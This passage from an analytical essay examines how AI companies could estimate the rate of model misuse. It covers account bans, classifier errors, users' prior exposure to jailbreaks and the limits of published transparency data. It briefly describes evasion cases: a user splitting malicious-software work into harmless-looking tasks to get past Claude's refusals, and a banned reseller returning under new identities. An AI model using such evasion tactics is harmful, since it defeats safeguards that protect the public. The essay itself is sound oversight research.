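Suppose, in another invented service with a million accounts, that 1% of accounts are high-risk and the others never misuse the model. Each high-risk account has a 20% chance of misusing it in any month, and the company bans the account in 80% of those cases. The misuse rate is 0.20% in the first month. Every month, 16% of the remaining high-risk accounts disappear, so after six months the rate has fallen to about 0.07%, although no user has changed their behaviour and the model is no harder to misuse. (We assume that nobody joins. Banned users who returned under new accounts would slow the decline.)

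Epidemiologists call this the depletion of susceptibles. *Target Trial Emulation in Observational Research* explains that people at high risk of a drug's side effects may stop taking it, or suffer the side effect, before a study begins. Those still taking the drug then make it look safer than it is. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* gives hormone replacement therapy as an example of this bias. The observational study that suggested a benefit for the heart compared women already on the therapy with women who weren't, whereas the trial that found harm followed women from when they were assigned to start it.

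Depletion also distorts a randomised comparison that runs for several months. Suppose a safeguard cuts each high-risk user's chance of misuse from 20% to 10% a month. The company then bans fewer people in the group with the safeguard, so more high-risk accounts remain there.

| Month | High-risk accounts left per million at the start, no safeguard | Misuse rate, no safeguard | Misuse rate with safeguard | Ratio |
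|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.200% | 0.100% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 7,056 | 0.142% | 0.085% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4,979 | 0.100% | 0.072% | 0.72 |
| 7 | 3,513 | 0.071% | 0.061% | 0.86 |

By the seventh month, the safeguard appears to prevent only 14% of misuse, although it still halves the risk for every user. The company should therefore base its estimate on the first month, or count every account that has misused the model at least once since the trial began.

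A long look-back window limits the sample to old accounts, which have survived earlier bans. Their misuse rate may be well below r0 for the service as a whole, so the company can't use it as an upper limit.

*Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Her, Rouette and colleagues, 2024) explains how new-user designs avoid depletion by following each patient from the start of treatment. A company can do the same by comparing accounts in their first month. If the overall rate falls but the first-month rate stays the same, bans are a likely explanation for the fall. To compare two models, the company could use what Her and colleagues call an active comparator design, comparing people who open their first account with either model in the same month. This leaves fewer accounts to study.

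### The privacy cost of tracking exposure

Riis and colleagues could measure the error in their look-back windows because Denmark records every child's prescriptions for years. An AI company that wanted equally complete records of exposure would have to keep conversations for much longer, link accounts across companies, or find out what its users read elsewhere.

Most of the people in such a record would have done nothing wrong. In the service with 100,000 exposed users, only 526 of them misuse the model in a given month. The rest may include security researchers, journalists and people who were just curious, and they would be harmed if the record leaked or if the company began to treat exposure as grounds for suspicion. Users who knew about the tracking might also open separate accounts or delete their histories, which would make the record less complete.

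A company's need to catch people who repeatedly misuse its model may justify keeping long-term records of confirmed misuse, but not of everything a user has read or tried.

The statistical gain from tracking everyone is also modest. Raising the share of exposed users that the company identifies from 40% to 80% would lower the upper limit on r0 from 0.082% to 0.063%, and would require labelling another 40,000 people. The two surveys described above would involve about 1,100 people and, if they answered honestly, would place r0 between 0.044% and 0.062%. The formula for r0 uses only the exposed share from each survey, so an outside organisation could collect the answers and give the company two percentages without telling it who had seen a jailbreak.

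## What published data on AI misuse can support

To estimate the misuse rate among unexposed users of a real model, an outsider would need to know how many accounts are active, how many of them the company's classifier flags, how often the classifier is wrong, and roughly how many users have prior exposure. AI companies publish quite a lot about misuse, mostly selected cases and counts of banned accounts. No company appears to have published all these figures for the same service and period.

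### Cases that companies choose to describe

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found them. The researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to match the user's methods to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They don't report how many banned accounts they left out or how many accounts were active that year, so a misuse rate cannot be calculated from these 832 accounts.

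The selection may also have favoured persistent users, because an account that Anthropic blocked after one malicious request would leave little to analyse.

We also can't tell from percentages within such a sample which users are riskier. Of the 832 accounts, 80% misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If 80% of all active accounts also used Claude Code, its users would be no more likely than others to misuse the model. If only 20% did, its users would be 16 times as likely. Similarly, even if all 832 users had seen jailbreak prompts, we would need to know how common that is among users in general to tell whether exposed users are riskier.

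The sample does not reliably show trends. Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk and found that the share with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share could even rise without any increase in risky accounts. In an invented example, 134 of 400 accounts are risky in the first half. If a new filter then stops most low-risk users before they leave much detail, the second half might have 134 risky accounts out of 239, or 56%.

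A sample of confirmed cases that recorded exposure could still help estimate x, the share of misusing accounts whose users have prior exposure, in the formula r0 = (1 − x)p / (1 − π). Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity for this analysis, so it could have counted how many accounts included a known jailbreak text. The share that did would be a rough lower limit on x for these accounts, since some exposed users leave no trace.

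Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, is even less suitable for estimating a rate. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse". The report also describes a more systematic search, covering 30 days of activity associated with what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions. The search found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science, but Anthropic counted projects rather than accounts and doesn't give the number of accounts it searched.

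OpenAI's case studies have the same limits. In one of them, OpenAI describes its selection of banned accounts as a "limited snapshot".

### Why a new account may not be a new user

Selected cases can show that an assumption fails, but not how often. Anthropic's September report describes a reseller that gave people access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities.

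This operator already knew that Claude would refuse some requests, and had built a way to send them to another company's model. But the new accounts started with empty histories, so anyone searching them for earlier jailbreak attempts would have classed them as unexposed. The reseller had also hidden the content of conversations by using a service that retained no data, so such a search would fail however far back it went.

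A few previously banned users who return can greatly inflate the misuse rate among new accounts. Suppose people open 10,000 accounts in a month, and 100 of these belong to users the company has banned before. If 20% of the returning users and 0.05% of the others misuse the model, there are 20 cases among the returning users and about 5 among the rest. The first-month rate is then about 0.25%, five times the rate among users who are really new. A company that reports a first-month rate should therefore estimate how many new accounts belong to people it has banned.

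An account may also have several users. Anthropic found one that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. If 12 people share an account and each independently has a 10% chance of prior exposure, the chance that at least one of them has been exposed is 72%. An "exposed" label on such an account is therefore weak evidence that the person who misused the model had been exposed.

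Some organisations open accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI laboratories that were using Claude's answers to train their own models. That is nearly 29 times the number of accounts Guru and colleagues analysed.

### Counts of banned accounts

Anthropic publishes six-month totals of the accounts it bans. The figures below come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the January 2026 and August 2025 editions of the same page, and its predecessor, *Platform Security* (2025).

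| Period | Banned accounts | Rules mentioned as grounds for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | Usage policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, region policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, region policy |

The number of bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't mean misuse did. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason for the ban. Someone who uses Claude for homework in a country Anthropic doesn't serve breaks the region policy without getting any prohibited help. The increase could also reflect more users, better detection, or more accounts opened in bulk.

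The total number of bans may also include bans of people who asked for prohibited help but didn't get it, and these people wouldn't count towards the misuse rate p.

Appeals data also can't be used to measure how often Anthropic bans harmless accounts. In the first half of 2026, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number of appeals. In the second half of 2024, the figures were 36,000 and 1,500, or about 4%. Some people banned by mistake may not have appealed, perhaps because opening another account was easier. Even a perfect count of mistaken bans wouldn't give a false positive rate without the number of harmless accounts to divide it by.

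Anthropic doesn't appear to publish a worldwide number of active accounts. For the European Union, it reports only that its average monthly users in the six months to 31 October 2025 were well below 45 million, the threshold for stricter rules. If it had 100 million active accounts worldwide, an invented figure, it would have banned the equivalent of 1.9% of them each month in the first half of 2026. But that percentage would reflect enforcement of all Anthropic's rules, and could be many times higher or lower than the misuse rate.

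### User numbers without a misuse count

OpenAI said on 31 July 2026 that its models had more than a billion active users (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*, 2026). But it doesn't appear to publish the total number of accounts it has banned or an estimate of how common misuse is.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* comes closest to providing a worldwide count of violations. It lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse reports, in the first half of 2026, or about one for every 8,000 active users. But this count covers only one kind of violation, and several reports may concern the same person. A user who uploads an illegal image also has not necessarily obtained any help from the model. At Anthropic, 84% of such reports in the same period came from matching files against known images.

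OpenAI also studies how people use ChatGPT, but those studies can't supply the missing data. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* sorts messages into 53 categories to measure how many different things each user does with the chatbot. The measure excludes banned users, which makes sense for a study of adoption but removes many of the people who matter for a misuse rate.

### What European reporting rules add

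The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they moderate content. Most must do so at least once a year, and very large ones twice, according to CADE's *First harmonised DSA transparency reports standardise platform content moderation data*. In October 2025, OpenAI put its European audience at more than 120 million a month, according to Euronews (2025). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission said it would classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which would move it into the twice-yearly group, according to The Irish Times's *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). OpenAI then had four months to comply with the additional obligations, according to Outlook Business.

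A common template for these reports took effect in July 2025. According to *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, a blog post about the first reports to follow it in full, the template asks for the precision and recall of automated detection. Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of flagged items that really break the rules. If a company reported both for accounts, along with the share it flags, an outsider could calculate the misuse rate:

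p = share flagged × precision / recall

The reports don't count accounts in this way. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, one piece of content can lead to several actions, such as removing it and closing the user's account, and OpenAI counts each action separately. It also reports warnings as suspensions of service. Dividing the number of actions by the number of users would therefore not give the share of users who broke the rules. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai and notes that the template doesn't always suit such a service.

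Even the user numbers may be unreliable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first harmonised reports from eight large social media platforms and found problems with the data from all of them. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands. Trujillo and colleagues could account for fewer than 29 million, even after adding every active business and the average number of foreign tourists to the country's 18 million residents. If an AI company overstated its user numbers by the same ratio, its misuse rate would come out about 40% too low.

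The template also doesn't seem to cover prior exposure. Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), a Danish-language page with the company's EU report, lists eleven files, including tables on appeals and repeat offences, automated moderation and monthly users, but none on what users had seen elsewhere.

### How common exposure is

There is less evidence about the exposed share π than about bans. Grosse and Ebert's survey may be the closest to a direct measurement, but its questions were about behaviour rather than exposure. The quarter of UK chatbot users who had tried to get around a refusal may include people who reworded their question without ever having seen a jailbreak prompt, and other respondents may have read such prompts without trying one. The exposed share could therefore be higher or lower than a quarter.

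Conversation logs suggest a much lower figure. At most 0.8% of the conversations that Zeng and colleagues examined contained a message that set off the jailbreak detector. But this is a share of conversations, not users, and it leaves out people who had read jailbreak prompts without using them on the sites the logs came from.

Logs may also miss people who evade safeguards in other ways. Anthropic's September report describes a user who split the development of malicious software into web-programming tasks that each looked harmless. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. The messages would look much the same whether the user invented this method or learned it from someone else.

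A company's logs also cover only its own service, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that malicious users may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

Nobody appears to have published work applying these bounds to AI misuse. Researchers have corrected for AI judges' errors, and Pinterest estimates how often its users view prohibited content, but both address detection rather than users' unobserved prior exposure. An AI company may have done the calculation privately, but outsiders can only do it with invented inputs.

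### A full calculation with invented inputs

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 active accounts and its classifier flags 0.30% of them in a month. The company doesn't know the other inputs exactly, but is willing to defend these ranges:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, d | 70% | 90% |
| False positive rate, h | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| Exposed share, π | 5% | 20% |
| Rate ratio, ρ | 3 | 20 |

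We assume that the classifier makes errors at the same rates for exposed and unexposed users. The calculation has two steps.

1. **Correct the flagged share for detection errors.** The misuse rate is p = (0.30% − h) / (d − h). It is lowest when the classifier flags many harmless accounts and misses little misuse, which gives 0.10% / 89.8% = 0.11%. With the fewest false positives and the lowest detection rate, it is 0.20% / 69.9% = 0.29%.
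2. **Allow for hidden exposure.** The rate among the unexposed is r0 = p / (1 + π(ρ − 1)). The divisor is 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 1.10 if exposure is rare and makes little difference, and 1 + 0.20 × 19 = 4.80 if it is common and makes a large difference.

The lowest possible r0 is the lowest p divided by the largest divisor, or 0.11% / 4.80 = 0.023%. The highest is 0.29% / 1.10 = 0.26%. So between about 230 and 2,600 of every million unexposed users misuse the model each month.

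The highest value is about 11 times the lowest. Detection error contributes a factor of about 2.6 (0.29% against 0.11%), which multiplies with a factor of about 4.4 from hidden exposure (4.80 against 1.10). If the company measured its classifier's errors perfectly but learned nothing about exposure, r0 would still be uncertain by a factor of 4.4.

With every input in the middle of its range, r0 is 0.081%. The company shouldn't present this as its best estimate, because it has no evidence that the middle values are the most likely.

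The calculation can also show which input is most worth measuring. Each row below assumes that the company learns the exact value of one input, and that this value is in the middle of the input's range.

| Input the company learns | Remaining range for r0 | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.023% to 0.26% | 11.2 |
| Detection rate (80%) | 0.026% to 0.23% | 8.7 |
| Exposed share (12.5%) | 0.033% to 0.23% | 6.9 |
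| False positive rate (0.15%) | 0.035% to 0.20% | 5.6 |
| Rate ratio (11.5) | 0.036% to 0.19% | 5.2 |

Learning the rate ratio helps most, but learning the false positive rate helps almost as much and is probably far easier. Reviewing flagged accounts is enough to estimate the false positive rate, whereas the rate ratio depends on what users have read elsewhere. A company with a limited budget should probably start by reviewing flagged accounts.

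These comparisons depend on the invented ranges. If the false positive rate could be as high as 0.29%, for example, nearly all the flagged accounts might be harmless. The lowest possible misuse rate would then be 0.011%, and detection error would contribute a factor of about 26, far more than hidden exposure. A company that does this calculation should publish the reasons for its ranges along with the result.

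#### The same calculation for the counterfactual rate

To calculate θ, the misuse rate if nobody had been exposed, the company needs one more assumption, such as that exposure multiplies misuse among exposed users by between 1 and 4.

If exposure has no effect on misuse (a multiplier of 1), θ equals p, which is at most 0.29%. θ is lowest when exposed users account for the largest possible share of cases. With π at 20% and ρ at 20, that share is 0.20 × 20 / 4.80 = 83%. Removing exposure would prevent at most three quarters of those cases, or 62.5% of all misuse, so θ is at least 37.5% of 0.11%, which is 0.042%.

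The range for θ is therefore 0.042% to 0.29%, a factor of about 7. It is narrower than the range for r0 because it assumes that exposure at most quadruples a user's risk. Exposed users can still misuse the model 20 times as often as others, with intent accounting for the rest of the difference. The company would have to justify the limit of 4.

### What a company would have to publish

Outsiders could repeat the calculation for r0 if a company published the following figures for the same service and month.

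| Figure | Why outsiders need it | Closest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of misuse, including whether refused requests count | To know what the rate measures | Usage policies, which don't define a rate |
| Number of active accounts, with an estimate of shared accounts and returning banned users | To use as the denominator | OpenAI's total of more than a billion active users |
| Share of accounts flagged, F | To start the calculation | Anthropic's total of bans on all grounds |
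| Share of flagged accounts that reviewers confirm, g | To remove false positives | Precision in the EU template |
| Detection rate, d, if possible separately for exposed and unexposed users | To add the misuse that the classifier missed | Recall in the EU template |
| Exposed share of all users, π, with the survey question and response rate | To find how many users are unexposed | None known |
| Exposed share of misusing accounts, x, from the same question | To find how much misuse comes from unexposed users | None known |

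The company should also publish the size of each sample and how it chose the accounts, especially those it used to measure the detection rate.

A company might reasonably object to publishing these figures, because separate detection rates for each kind of misuse could show attackers where its classifier is weakest. A single average, published some months later, would help attackers much less. The company could also give the figures to an outside auditor, who would check them and publish only the resulting range for r0.

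The last five figures in the table are enough to calculate the rate among unexposed users:

r0 = (1 − x)Fg / (d(1 − π))

Suppose the company from the full calculation reviews 1,000 flagged accounts and confirms misuse in 50% of them, give or take 3 percentage points. Its checks place the detection rate between 75% and 85%. Honest answers to two surveys place π between 8% and 12%, and x between 43% and 57%. r0 is then between 0.078% and 0.14%. The highest value is 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 11 times before the company collected this evidence.
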